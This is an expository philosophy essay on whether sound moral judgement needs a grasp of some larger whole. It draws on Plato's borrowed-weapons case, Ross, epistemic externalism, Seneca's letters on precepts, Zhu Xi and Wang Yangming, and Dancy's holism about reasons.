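# Whether moral judgement can rest on partial knowledge or requires grasping a whole system

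## The question and the different wholes it may refer to

A moral judgement is a conclusion that a particular act, person or arrangement is right or wrong, or better or worse than another. People who judge a broken promise, a tax or a colleague's conduct nearly always know only part of what might bear on the matter. Some philosophers hold that nobody can judge a single act or institution soundly without grasping some larger whole to which it belongs, while others hold that limited, local knowledge is often enough. The dispute is difficult partly because "the whole" has meant several different things, and partly because people who agree that an act's rightness depends on a whole often assume that a judge must know that whole.

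### The borrowed weapon

One of the oldest cases in the dispute comes from book I of Plato's *Republic*. Socrates is talking with Cephalus, an old man who values his wealth chiefly because it lets him die without debts to gods or men. Socrates asks whether justice is simply telling the truth and paying back what one has received, then offers a counterexample. A man takes weapons from a friend who is in his right mind, and the friend later goes mad and demands them back. Socrates presumes everyone would admit that the man should not return them, and that he should not tell only the truth to someone in that state. Cephalus agrees at once. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue, notes that banks were rare and that returning a deposit was the typical instance of just conduct throughout antiquity, so Socrates was testing the rule on a standard case.

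The friend's ownership of the weapons counts in favour of returning them. A fact that counts for or against an act without settling the matter is a contributory reason, often called a "pro tanto reason". The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, spoke of "prima facie duties", but apologised for the phrase because it suggests a first appearance that may be illusory, whereas he meant an objective feature of the situation. An overall verdict is the judgement one reaches after taking every relevant consideration into account. In this case, the verdict is that the man should keep the weapons. The same words can express either kind of claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that "it is wrong to break one's promises" may mean that every act of promise-breaking is wrong overall, or only that breaking a promise makes an act worse.

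A defeater is a further fact that cancels or reverses the force of a reason, or that removes the justification for a belief. In a non-moral example from the same encyclopedia entry, the fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if someone believes they have just taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, the fact that it looks red is a reason for them to believe it is blue.

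It is not obvious how the friend's madness affects the reason for returning his weapons. Socrates soon gets agreement that the deposit is still due to the madman "in a sense", though one must not hand it over. On that reading, the friend's ownership is still a reason to return the weapons, but the danger outweighs it. Ross similarly holds that someone who justifiably breaks a promise to relieve distress still feels compunction and still owes the other party some amends. On a rival reading, the madness cancels the friend's claim while it lasts, so his demand gives the borrower no reason to return the weapons. The view that reasons can change their force in this way from one context to another is called holism about reasons. On either reading, the madness is a defeater for the borrower's belief that he should return the weapons, in the sense that once he learns of it, he is no longer justified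 in holding that belief.

### Four things a judge may lack

The borrower who has not yet heard the news lacks a fact about the situation. This is the most familiar kind of ignorance, and the remedy is to find out more, but it is hard to say when he would know enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* observes that exceptions to moral principles are common and that exceptions to those exceptions are not unusual. Suppose the madness was a fever that broke yesterday. Then the borrower should apparently return the weapons after all, unless the physician expects the fever back by evening. Each new fact reverses the verdict, and nothing in the case shows that another fact won't reverse it again.

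A borrower could have all of this information, hear his friend raving and predict what the friend will do with a sword, yet still think that ownership is the only thing that counts. More facts would not help him, because he lacks a grasp of everything that matters morally. Ross listed such things: duties arising from one's promises and past wrongs, duties of gratitude, justice, beneficence and self-improvement, and a duty not to injure others. At least two of these bear on the weapons, since the borrower promised to return them and people may get hurt if he does. Ross offered the list "without claiming completeness or finality", so the right judgement in some cases may depend on a consideration missing from it.

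A third deficiency is the lack of a theory that explains and justifies the judgement. Cephalus seems to lack one. He sees that the weapons should not be returned, but when Socrates points out that his account of justice has therefore failed, he hands the argument to his son Polemarchus and leaves to attend the sacrifices. Polemarchus proposes that justice gives each person his due, then that it benefits friends and harms enemies, and Socrates refutes both proposals. In this passage, at least, Socrates reasons from the case to the theory, using the judgement about the weapons to reject a definition. A defender of theory can reply that Socrates was not entitled to use the judgement this way until someone had justified it.

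The purpose of such a theory is also somewhat ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which people can use to decide what to do. It illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success consists in but is nearly useless as advice, while "have a diversified portfolio" is decent advice but explains much less. A borrower could lack the standard and still have plenty of guides.

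Lastly, a judge may lack knowledge of all the consequences, or of the best social order. If the man refuses to return the weapons, his friend may do something worse with his bare hands, or recover and thank him, or never trust anyone with a deposit again, and each of these outcomes has further effects. Ross thought that any act will probably, in time, do good or harm to many people, and is therefore prima facie right or wrong in ways the agent knows nothing about. The best social order is a different kind of whole, since it concerns what arrangements there ought to be and not what will happen. It includes whether private citizens should keep weapons at all and who ought to have charge of a madman's property. In the later books of the *Republic*, Socrates describes an entire city to say what justice is, and a reader might suspect that the question about the weapons also can't be answered until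 the city has been described.

A judge can have one of these deficiencies without the others. Someone who foresaw every consequence might not know which of them mattered, and a sensible child may know the relevant facts and care about the right things without having a theory. An argument that a judge needs one of these wholes therefore does not show that a judge needs another, although the four are easy to confuse when they are all called "the whole picture".

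### What rightness depends on, and what a judge must know

Two claims need separating. The first, the dependence claim, is that whether something is right depends on a larger whole. Let *L* be the part of the matter that the judge has grasped, *W* the whole, and *V*(*W*) the correct verdict given that whole. The claim is then that *L* does not fix the verdict, because two possible wholes, *W*₁ and *W*₂, both contain *L* but *V*(*W*₁) differs from *V*(*W*₂). Plato's case gives such a pair, where the whole is the facts of the situation. The friend, the weapons and the words of the demand are the same in both, but the friend is sane in only one.

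The knowledge requirement is the stronger claim that a person must grasp *W* to judge soundly. Unlike the dependence claim, it is about the person judging rather than the act being judged.

Ross held a strong form of the dependence claim. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* he wrote that an act is one's duty "in virtue of its whole nature and of nothing less than this". He compared an act to a body pulled by several forces, each of which gives it a tendency to move in some direction, though its actual movement depends on all of them. In a footnote he admitted that he had overstated the view, since much of what an act brings about makes no difference to its rightness, but he added that no element "can be dismissed without consideration as indifferent". This last remark is about what a judge has to do, so it is a step towards the knowledge requirement, and it does not follow from anything Ross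 had said about acts.

The correctness of a judgement can depend on a whole system without the person who makes it having to know that system. Whether a thermometer's reading of 20 degrees is correct, for example, depends on many conditions: the glass has no crack, the bore is even, the maker printed the scale in the right place, the sun is not shining on the bulb, and mercury expands with heat as it always has. If any of these changed, the same reading could go with a different temperature. But a person who glances at the thermometer and decides to put on a coat need know hardly any of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), David Armstrong used the thermometer in 1973 to analyse non-inferential knowledge, the kind that a person does not reach by reasoning from other beliefs. On his analysis, such a belief indicates the truth as dependably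 as a good thermometer indicates the temperature. Similarly, Dretske's *Epistemology and Information* describes how a person in normal light can see, and hence know, what colour the walls are without having checked the light. On the view Dretske describes, which philosophers call externalism, the light must be normal, but nobody has to know that it is.

Not everyone accepts this, even for simple perceptual beliefs. Keith Lehrer argued that a person to whom something looks red cannot justifiably conclude that it is red without also knowing that the conditions are standard and that he is a normal observer. Alston, in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, agrees that the conditions must be right but questions whether the person must also know that they are: "Why is it not enough that it be so?" Alston thinks Lehrer confused being justified in a belief with establishing that one is justified. Someone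 who wants to establish that their belief is justified needs information about the conditions, but whether they need it to be justified is a separate question.

We need not decide between Alston and Lehrer here. Even if Lehrer is right, it is because justification places its own demand on the believer, and that demand is an additional premise. In its most general form, the missing premise would be that a judgement is sound only if the person who makes it grasps every condition on which its truth depends. Together with the dependence claim, this premise entails the knowledge requirement. In this form, however, the premise is hardly more than a restatement of the requirement, so anyone who relies on it needs to give some reason for believing it.

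There are several reasons, and they differ greatly in strength. One appeals to the KK thesis, which Jaeger (2004) states as the claim that to know something, a person must also know that they know it. Dretske rejected this thesis. If it were true, and if knowing that one knows meant knowing that all the background conditions hold, the borrower would have a lot to check. A related idea is that a knower must be able to rule out every possible defeater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Thomas's 2011 complaint that an argument for moral principles has relied on inflated assumptions of this kind.

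Ross thought that a statement expresses knowledge only if it is self-evident or follows validly from what is self-evident. Since we are never certain that an act has no wrong-making feature we have missed, judgements about particular duties never amount to knowledge. Ross thought they could still be reasonable opinions, because people who reflect as best they can on the features they do perceive are more likely to do their duty than people who act without reflection, and "with this greater likelihood we must be content".

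A more modest premise, and perhaps a more plausible one, is that the unseen part of the whole reverses verdicts so often that a judgement made without it is little better than a guess. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that one in every thousand lenders who ask for their weapons back has gone mad, and that the borrower has no means of telling which. The judgement "I should return them" will then be correct 999 times in 1,000. If half the lenders had gone mad, the same judgement on the same evidence would be correct as often as the toss of a coin. The dependence claim is equally true in both populations. What separates them is how often the missing fact matters, and nobody can read that off the dependence claim; it takes evidence about lenders. (One might also think that 999 in 1,000 is not good enough when the remaining case may end in a killing, but that is a point about what the borrower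 should do with his estimate.)

### True, justified, or understood

The word "soundly" in the knowledge requirement is also ambiguous, because a judgement can meet one standard, such as truth, and fail another, such as justification. A borrower who covets the weapons might persuade himself that he need not return them, unaware that his friend went mad that morning. His judgement would be true, but he would have no justification for it. Process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when a generally reliable mental process produced it, counts wishful thinking as unreliable, and people who reject the theory can still agree that the man was merely lucky. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes Lehrer, who holds that someone who accepts a claim without evidence and turns out to be right still does not know it.

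Conversely, a judgement can be justified but apparently mistaken, as when a careful borrower dines with his friend, finds him perfectly lucid, and returns the weapons the next morning, by which time the friend has lost his mind. Ross noted that many people would call an act right if it is what the agent should think his duty on all the evidence available. On that view, the borrower judged correctly, and hidden facts do not affect rightness in the way the dependence claim supposes. Ross disagreed. He thought that a person who moved from partial to perfect knowledge and saw that a different act had been his duty would call that act the right one, while adding that nobody should blame him for what he did. Ross therefore saw much truth in describing the right act as a fortunate act.

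Philosophers also dispute what justification requires, and one of Dretske's examples bears on Cephalus. Imagine a meter for some quantity *Q* that is perfectly reliable below 100 and erratic above it. A user unaware of this defect reads "84" and believes it. The meter would not have shown 84 unless *Q* were 84, but the user would have trusted a reading of 104 just as readily. Dretske reports that philosophers divide over whether such a user knows the value of *Q*, and does not take sides. The rule "return what you have received" looks rather like this meter, since it works well for sane lenders and badly for mad ones. A man who follows it blindly does the right thing if his friend happens to be sane, but he would have returned a weapon to a mad friend just as readily. Laurence BonJour raises a similar problem with the example of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but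 no evidence that he has it. When a belief about the President's whereabouts simply comes to Norman, it seems to BonJour that he is not justified in holding it, however reliable the power may be. Someone who shares that reaction will want the moral judge to have some reason to trust their own judgement, which is still a much smaller demand than a grasp of the whole.

Showing that one understands a moral judgement is different from having a true and justified one. Suppose a physician whom the borrower has good reason to trust tells him to keep the weapons locked away, without explaining why. The borrower's judgement is now true and justified, but he may not know why it is true, and so may not know what to do if the madman asks for his cloak instead. Moral understanding is a grasp of why something is right or wrong, not merely knowledge that it is. According to Shorey, Plato's Socrates had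 this contrast in mind when he ironically treated the poets as inspired but not wise, because they could not explain their own fine sayings. Alston likewise warns against confusing being justified in a belief with the activity of justifying it, and the borrower can be justified in his belief without being much good at justifying it.

If judging "soundly" only means judging truly, the knowledge requirement fails, because the covetous borrower knows next to nothing and still judges truly. The requirement is a serious claim only if "soundly" means something more demanding, and whether it holds may then depend on the meaning chosen. A philosopher could consistently hold that the physician's word is all the justification the borrower needs, and also that nobody without a theory of justice understands why the madman may have his cloak back but not his sword.

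## Whether advice on one part of life needs a doctrine of the whole

The physician who tells the borrower to lock the weapons away is giving him a precept, which is advice for one kind of situation. Stoic philosophers disputed whether precepts are any use without a doctrine about life as a whole. Seneca (c. 1 BCE–65 CE), tutor and adviser to the emperor Nero, examined the dispute in two long letters to his friend Lucilius. A similar dispute arose in China. Zhu Xi (1130–1200), whose commentaries later became the basis of the imperial examinations, held that fully virtuous action requires a grasp of the pattern that runs through all things. Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a general and statesman who had made himself ill trying to find this pattern, came to disagree. An important question in both disputes is whether people must grasp the whole to do the right thing, or only to be perfectly good.

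### Aristo's case against precepts

Seneca, in *On the Value of Advice*, sets out three positions. Some philosophers accept only precepts for particular roles, such as how a husband should treat his wife, a father bring up his children or a master rule his slaves. They reject the rest of philosophy as too remote from practical needs. Seneca does not name them, as Dihle observes, but he mocks them for supposing that anyone could advise on part of life without first knowing the whole. The Stoic Aristo instead dismisses precepts as old wives' sayings and thinks that a person needs only the doctrines of philosophy, above all the definition of the supreme good. Cleanthes, another Stoic, holds that precepts are useful but feeble unless they derive from such doctrines.

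These doctrines are not rules of conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Seneca* (2007), they are the most abstract teachings of the school, and the core claim of Stoic ethics is that only virtue is good. Aristo thinks that someone who has absorbed teachings of this kind can work out the rest. A javelin thrower practises on a fixed target until he can hit any target he likes, and in the same way a person who has learned how to live well has thereby learned how to live with a wife and children. His argument runs roughly as follows:

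1. What a person ought to do in any situation depends on what is truly good and bad.
2. Whoever fully understands what is good and bad can therefore work out what to do in any situation.
3. Whoever does not understand it cannot make use of a precept, because false beliefs stand in the way.

So precepts are unnecessary for people who understand the good and useless to people who do not. Aristo supports the third premise with the example of a miser, who will never learn to use money properly while he believes that money is a good. Aristo compares giving the miser precepts to telling a man whose eyes are covered how to walk, or to teaching a madman how to behave in public instead of treating the black bile that caused his madness.

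Aristo also argues that an obvious precept needs no adviser, while a doubtful one needs a proof, which is then enough without the precept. Finally, he complains that precepts would never end, whereas the laws of philosophy are concise and bind everyone. A man who marries a widow needs different advice from a man who marries a girl, and rich wives, poor wives, childless wives and stepmothers all need separate treatment, as do farmers and financiers.

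Seneca's best reply is to the second premise. A man cured of greed may still have no idea how to use money. A physician who removes a cataract can leave the rest to nature, since nature gives us our eyesight, but we do not learn our duty in every case from nature. Seneca thinks that even people with sound doctrines go wrong through "want of practice in discovering the demands of a particular situation".

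Aristo's own examples help Seneca here. However good the thrower's arm is, he still has to see where the new target stands, and practice on a fixed target did not teach him that. Similarly, to get from "only virtue is good" to "be patient with this stepson", one needs several further premises about stepsons, and about this one in particular. The long list of wives also works against Aristo. If the difference between a widow and a girl matters to how a husband should behave, then a concise doctrine that mentions neither leaves him to discover the difference for himself. If it does not matter, precepts need not be so numerous after all. (Seneca takes something like the latter line. He says that precepts are not numberless where important things are concerned, and that even the slight variations of time, place and person allow for general advice.)

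Seneca answers the dilemma about proofs by saying that people often know an obvious thing without paying attention to it, and that a legal expert's opinion holds good even when he gives no reasons. He adds that wisdom comes slowly and people have to act in the meantime. Someone who waits until he can see the best course for himself will make mistakes while he waits, and those mistakes will delay wisdom further. Seneca compares advice to a writing teacher guiding a child's fingers along the outlines of letters before the child can form them alone.

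Scholars disagree about whether Seneca's precepts are rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that cases such as the widow's may only sharpen a student's sense of what matters in a situation. If so, studying precepts is mostly practice in judging single cases, and Aristo's pupils lack that practice.

### Why precepts are not enough

The philosophers who wanted only precepts argued that precepts are sufficient for the happy life because it consists in upright conduct, which precepts produce. They added that a pilot learns his craft from precepts about the tiller and the sails. Seneca replies in *On the Usefulness of Basic Principles* that a pilot's art concerns one of the tools of life, and that hope, greed and fear can interfere with it from outside, whereas the art of living has to deal with them directly.

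Seneca gives several reasons why precepts alone are not enough. A person who has only precepts cannot act well consistently. He will sometimes act rightly through luck or practice, but he will not know why his action was right and has no standard for judging whether it was. Precepts also leave out the motive. We honour people who sit with a sick friend, but those who do it hoping for a legacy are like vultures waiting for a carcass. In another of Seneca's examples, Octavius paid 5,000 sesterces for an enormous mullet that the emperor Tiberius had sent to market. The price disgraced Octavius but not the person who had bought the fish as a present for Tiberius, though Seneca is inclined to blame him too.

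Seneca's argument about the comparative value of things comes closest to showing that advice requires knowledge of a whole. A man can learn from precepts what he owes his friends and how to look after his property, but if the two conflict, he needs to know what each is worth. Seneca concludes that nobody has a right attitude of mind without having learned "the laws of life as a whole" and reached a proper judgement about everything. He adds that one must know what virtue is, including whether a person who has one virtue has the others. These requirements seem to go further than the argument allows. A man choosing between his friend and his money needs to know how friendship compares with money, and he could know this while being quite wrong about exile, fame or the gods.

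Seneca also argues that his opponents refute themselves, because "precepts are sufficient and doctrines are superfluous" is itself a doctrine. Perhaps it is, but holding one general belief about how to live does not show that they need a theory of the supreme good before they can advise a husband. Seneca also admits that some people have made great progress by obeying precepts alone, which he attributes to their favourable temperaments. If this is right, most people need doctrines to help them act well, but good conduct is possible without them.

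### Zhu Xi and the pattern in things

For Zhu Xi, the whole is *li*, usually translated as "pattern" or "principle". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhu Xi*, he compared it to the grain in wood, the lines in jade and the veins in a leaf, and thought people should look for it by observing things rather than by abstract reasoning. Everything consists of li and *qi*, a vital stuff, and li shows more fully in things whose qi is clearer. Walker, in *Knowledge, Action, and Virtue in Zhu Xi*, explains that there is ultimately one li in everything and that its content is moral, since Zhu identifies it with benevolence, righteousness, propriety and wisdom. Humans display these virtues most clearly, but tigers have fathers and sons, and bees have rulers and ministers. When a puzzled student asked how a writing brush could manifest benevolence, Zhu replied that it did so "subtly,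 in minute aspects". Bryan Van Norden, a translator of Zhu, suggests that the brush shows benevolence by being useful and propriety by being ornamental.

Walker attributes to Zhu an "investigation thesis", which holds that nobody acts fully virtuously without having investigated li in things, apart from a few sages who understand li from birth. This investigation comes late in a person's education. Children start with lesser learning, which consists of ritual, music, archery, calligraphy, mathematics and basic character training. It gives them decent motives and teaches them what to do. In greater learning, students investigate why they should do it. Zhu warned that students who neglected the lesser learning would get nothing from the greater, and might even harm themselves.

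Zhu's reasons for the thesis resemble Seneca's. An archer who fixes his attention on the bull's-eye is more likely to hit it, and someone who understands benevolence sees more clearly what he is aiming at. Someone who understands why he should do a kind act can also do it for that reason rather than for some incidental advantage. Understanding also protects people from temptation. Zhu thinks that a man who is about to do something good but feels drawn to something bad does not know the good well enough. Zhu meant knowledge that a student has thoroughly absorbed. Virág (2019) describes in *Moral Psychology and Cultivating the Self* how Zhu wanted students to recite a text and enter into it imaginatively until it became their own.

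The argument from acting for the right reasons does not seem to require anything as large as li. Someone who sits with a sick friend because the friend is frightened is acting for the reason that makes the visit good, and he can know this without knowing about the rest of the cosmos. The legacy hunter has a bad motive, but not obviously because he lacks a cosmology. The arguments from reliability and temptation are better, since they concern how people behave over a lifetime, but they depend on whether study makes people steadier. Walker mentions a finding by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust that ethics professors behave much like other professors. He replies on Zhu's behalf that investigation is necessary for full virtue but not sufficient, so the professors may have missed their lesser learning. The reply is fair, but it leaves the thesis without much evidence in its favour.

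Zhu's description of the investigation also limits what he can require of people who have not finished it. In his commentary on the *Great Learning*, a short Confucian classic, students start from the li they already know and push further, until one day everything comes together, "like something suddenly cracking open". The sixteenth-century Korean Confucian T'oegye, in *The Diagram of the Great Learning*, advised students who got stuck on one matter to put it aside and investigate another, because the results would accumulate and eventually help them understand the first. If students reach the whole by way of its parts, some of their judgements about the parts must be sound enough to build on before they grasp the whole.

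### Wang Yangming and the bamboo

As a young man, Wang Yangming discussed with his friend Qian the idea that becoming a sage requires investigating everything in the world. This seemed to require tremendous energy, so Wang pointed to the bamboos in front of a pavilion and told Qian to investigate those. Qian thought about them day and night and fell ill on the third day. Wang blamed a lack of stamina and tried it himself, but he could not find their li, or pattern, either, and fell ill on the seventh day. The two agreed that sagehood was beyond them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming*, which quotes the story, doubts that they were applying Zhu Xi's method correctly, since Zhu thought the best way to learn about li was to study the classics.

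Wang later decided that he had been looking in the wrong place. He held that li is fully present in every mind, so a person needs only to exercise "pure knowing", the innate moral awareness that the ancient Confucian Mencius saw in infants' love for their parents. The *Great Learning* says that people extend their knowledge through *ge wu*. Zhu took this to mean investigating things, but Wang took it to mean rectifying them, which meant correcting one's thoughts and whatever they are about. David Nivison compares Wang's "extending" to extending one's arm rather than one's vocabulary.

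Wang also denied that anyone can know what is right and fail to do it. A person who smells a foul odour hates it at once, without deciding to, and Wang thought that moral knowledge works the same way. On this view, a student who plagiarises an essay and says he knew it was wrong did not really know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he might have known it but had no motive to act on it, just as one can understand someone who says "I am hungry" without wanting to eat oneself. But it finds Wang's idea that people already know their basic obligations somewhat plausible. A teacher can easily work out that she should mark essays promptly, and the hard part is not putting it off.

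Wang believed that each mind is one with the pattern of the universe, so he could accept that what is right depends on that whole pattern while denying that anyone has to study it. His view is less convincing for complicated affairs, which Zhu thought intuition could not handle. Dai Zhen, an eighteenth-century critic, complained that Neo-Confucians such as Wang encouraged people to treat their own opinions as the judgements of an infallible moral sense. Someone who relies only on pure knowing does seem to have no obvious way to tell it from prejudice.

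### The "Platonic fantasy"

Plato makes a demand much like Zhu's in the *Symposium*, where Socrates reports the teaching of a prophetess called Diotima. A lover starts with beautiful bodies and climbs, through beautiful souls, laws and kinds of knowledge, to the Form of Beauty, the eternal and unchanging thing that makes all other beautiful things beautiful. Only someone who contemplates this Form can produce true virtue, and other people produce only images of it. Walker, in *"Platonic Fantasy" or Platonic Insight?*, suggests that contemplation may have this effect because philosophers who know what beauty is can tell which traits of character really are beautiful, even in new situations, and can choose those traits for what they are. Someone who has correct opinions but lacks this knowledge may choose the same traits for qualities that happen to accompany them.

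Rosalind Hursthouse, a contemporary virtue ethicist, calls the idea that only philosophers can be really virtuous "the Platonic fantasy". She thinks people can be fully virtuous without having spent "clockable hours" working out an account of acting well. As Walker (2013) notes, she agrees with Aristotle that one needs practical wisdom to exercise virtues like courage. But she denies that this wisdom must include a picture of acting well so comprehensive that a person could apply it, and justify applying it, in every suitable case.

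Walker finds four worries in the complaints of Hursthouse and Wang. One, the rationalism worry, is that a virtuous person would have to deduce each act from li. Walker replies that Zhu compares knowledge to eyesight. The sage's understanding stays in the background and makes the important features of a situation stand out, so he recognises what to do without calculating. This avoids the gap that Seneca found between Aristo's doctrine and the particular case, but it also weakens the argument for needing to understand li. If the sage simply sees that his friend needs company, a perceptive person with much less understanding might see it too.

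One objection is that the thesis is elitist because it excludes nearly everybody from virtue. Walker answers that lesser learning is enough to make someone basically good and able to act reliably well in ordinary circumstances. He compares the sage to a student who earns an A and the ordinary good person to one who earns a B+, and he thinks calling both fully virtuous would be a kind of grade inflation. Zhu also believed that almost anyone could become a sage with enough dedication. Hursthouse could accept much of this and still disagree, because she claimed that people who have never studied philosophy can be fully virtuous.

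The worry that Zhu demands too much has some basis in his own words. He told students to forget about eating and sleeping, and he compared learning to pulling a boat upstream. Walker reads these remarks as a coach's exaggerations. Zhu also told students to rest, and to read half a page where they had planned to read a whole one. Wang's week with the bamboo was not in keeping with that advice.

The remaining objection is that investigating bamboo, even if it is not too hard, may have nothing to do with how to treat one's parents. Walker replies that the same li runs through both, so tracing it where it is faint gives a more general grasp of it, which improves one's understanding of human affairs. Walker acknowledges that this presupposes controversial metaphysical views, including that Confucian virtue pervades the cosmos. A reader who does not share these views has little reason to study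 bamboo, though they still have a reason to study people and the classics.

### Right acts and perfect virtue

The Stoics distinguished appropriate actions from perfectly correct ones, which helps to settle how much Seneca was asking for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both fools and the wise can perform appropriate actions, which take proper account of things like health and wealth, but only the wise act perfectly correctly, because their actions express a consistent state of soul. Seneca grants that a man will do what he should if someone warns him, though some of his other sentences sound as if nobody without doctrines can do anything right. He says that doing what one should is not enough, because the credit lies in the way one does it. So he thinks a doctrine of the whole is necessary for perfect virtue but not for every right act.

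On Walker's reading, the same is true of Zhu and of Diotima, who praises poets and lawgivers for the virtue they have brought about in their cities. Walker's case for Zhu partly reconstructs what Zhu could say to his critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers more direct support, reporting that Zhu sometimes told his students that well-disposed people with no moral schooling can be more discerning than some academicians. Aristo is the exception, or the closest to one, because he thought advice was wasted on anyone with false beliefs about the good. But advice can still change what such a person does, as when a miser repays a loan because a friend reminded him.

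The difference between perfect virtue and a single right act also matters for judgement. A perfectly virtuous person judges well in every case, and so needs the knowledge that each case requires, which may amount to knowledge of everything that matters. Someone judging a single case needs only the knowledge required for that case. Proving that this person needs the whole too would mean showing that judging one case soundly requires the knowledge needed for all the others, and none of the arguments from steadiness, motive or temptation does that.

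Zhu did set a higher standard for one class of judgements. He thought that the received norms work well in standard situations but that people sometimes have to break them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the situations that call for this to Socrates' case of the borrowed weapons. Because Zhu was wary of temptation, he wanted only people who had investigated things extensively to decide when to break the norms. Extensive investigation is still much less than a grasp of the whole, and even that much investigation seems too much to ask in some of his examples. Propriety forbade a man to take his sister-in-law's hand, but Mencius said that he should take it if she was drowning. The man has to see that she is drowning and that her life matters more than the rule, and he can see both without much study.

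## Reasons that change with context

The man who pulls his sister-in-law out of the water assumes that her drowning is a reason to take her hand, and it is hard to think of anything that would stop it from being one. Most reasons seem less secure. Jonathan Dancy is the leading defender of moral particularism, the view that sound moral thought does not depend on general principles. (Generalism is the view that it does.) He thinks that a fact can favour an act in one case and make no difference, or even count against the act, in another. If Dancy is right, someone who notices a reason may not know which way it counts until he has looked at the rest of the situation, and it is not obvious where he could safely stop looking.

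### Dancy's cases

Dancy defends the holism about reasons introduced with the borrowed weapons, and he first supported it with examples. Selim Berker collected several of them in a seminar handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013). The pleasure an act would give someone is usually a reason for him to do it, but Dancy thinks the pleasure Little Joe gets from squashing worms in the rain is a reason for him not to. The pain an act would cause is usually a reason against it, but if every right action pains Satan, his pain is no reason to avoid right actions. Someone who borrows a book from a friend normally has a reason to return it to her, but not if the friend stole it from the library. A fact can even be a reason both for and against the same act. If a journal has already published two of an author's articles on a topic, that gives the editor a reason to accept a third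 and a reason to refuse it.

Some of these cases are more convincing than others. A hedonistic utilitarian, who thinks that pleasure always counts in favour of an act, will say that Joe's pleasure does too, and that we are repelled by his character. Dancy later relied on a more general argument. He thinks that reasons for belief, ordinary practical reasons and aesthetic reasons all vary with context (a metaphor may be effective in one poem and trite in another), and that it would be very odd if moral reasons alone did not. Berker replies that this is not settled even for reasons for belief. For example, it is much less clear that whatever supports the belief that 1 + 2 = 3 could count against it in another context.

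Dancy also distinguishes a reason from the other facts that affect it. If a woman has promised to help a friend move house, her promise is a reason to help. An enabler allows another fact to be a reason without itself counting in favour of the action. One enabler here is that nobody forced her to promise. A disabler stops another fact from being a reason, as a threat would have done. An intensifier makes a reason stronger and an attenuator makes it weaker. In one of Dancy's examples, a stranger's need is a reason to help her, and it is a stronger reason if nobody else is around. If a doctor is already running towards her, that presumably attenuates it. Enablers, disablers, intensifiers and attenuators can all have enablers and disablers of their own.

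In *Moral Generalism*, Väyrynen (2006) compares the distinction to one we make about causes. Water and light make a plant grow only if there is no frost, but the absence of frost is not part of what makes it grow.

### Atomism and the growing reason

Atomism is the view that a fact which counts in favour of an act in one case does so in every case. An atomist has two main ways to answer the example of the forced promise. One is to say that Dancy has described only part of the reason, and that the whole reason is that the woman *freely* promised. Garrett Cullity sets out Joseph Raz's argument for this reply in his half of the symposium *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002). Raz argues that nothing about value is arbitrary, so if a fact seems to be a reason in one case and not in another, some difference between the cases must explain why. But a reason for an act just is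 what counts in its favour, so it would be strange to leave that difference out of the reason.

An atomist can also accept that some reasons vary, but only because they derive from reasons that do not. For example, the fact that Dancy's son Hugh is expecting him in London is sometimes a reason for Dancy to go there and sometimes not. An atomist can say that it is a reason only when Dancy has promised to go, and that the promise is the underlying reason.

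In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy replies to the first move that we would have to keep adding conditions to the reason: that nobody forced the promise, then that the promised act is not immoral. If we ever finished, the full list would guarantee that there is a reason somewhere in it, but that guarantee is not itself a reason. Berker doubts that the list is so long, since he finds it hard to think of more than three or four conditions for any one of Dancy's cases.

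This dispute makes less difference than one might expect to what a judge must know. Whether the absence of a threat is part of the woman's reason or only a condition for it, she needs the same information about threats to tell whether she has the reason. Ross, who was an atomist about prima facie duties, also thought that unknown facts could overturn a verdict, by outweighing a reason instead of cancelling it. Holism adds that unknown facts can overturn contributory judgements as well. A borrower who knows only that he promised to return the weapons knows, on Ross's view, that he has at least some reason to return them, but on Dancy's view he might not know this.

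### From holism to the whole situation

Someone who thinks that moral judgement requires a grasp of the whole situation could therefore try to use holism as follows:

1. Any fact about a situation could be a defeater for the reasons in it.
2. A judge is justified in a verdict only if he has ruled out every possible defeater.
3. The possible defeaters have no limit.
4. So a justified judge must know the whole situation.

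Dancy does not draw this conclusion. He thinks experienced people often see what matters in a case without relying on principles. But if the premises are true, he may have to accept it.

Holism entails that for every reason there is some possible fact that would defeat it. It does not entail the much stronger claim that any fact could be a defeater. A threat or fraud can disable a promise, but the number of leaves on the tree outside apparently cannot. The leaves could matter in a contrived case. If a man promised to feed his neighbour's cat only on days when the tree had an odd number of leaves, he would have to count them to find out whether he had a reason to feed it. But they would matter only because of the peculiar terms of his promise, and someone who made an ordinary promise has no such reason to count leaves. The premise that any fact could be a defeater is therefore true only in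 the sense that any fact could be one in some situation or other.

A defender of the premise might appeal instead to supervenience, the principle that two situations cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. Most particularists accept this principle, which implies that a complete description of an act and the world around it settles whether the act is right. But Väyrynen points out in *Reasons and Moral Principles* that a complete description of a right act will include many facts that are irrelevant to its rightness.

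Roger Crisp thinks that some reasons count the same way in every context. Doing what one enjoys is sometimes prudent and sometimes cruel, and lying is sometimes dishonest and sometimes not. Crisp takes the ultimate reasons in such cases to be prudence, cruelty and dishonesty, which he thinks never change the way they count. In *Ethics without Reasons?* (2007), he therefore objects that none of Dancy's examples involve ultimate reasons. He also finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. The restriction to non-rational beings presumably excludes Satan, whose suffering might not count against an act. Dancy replies that even considerateness varies in how it counts. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but his sweat gives nobody a reason to do it. Rebecca Stangl takes a position between theirs, on which vices always count against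 an act but particular virtues can count either way.

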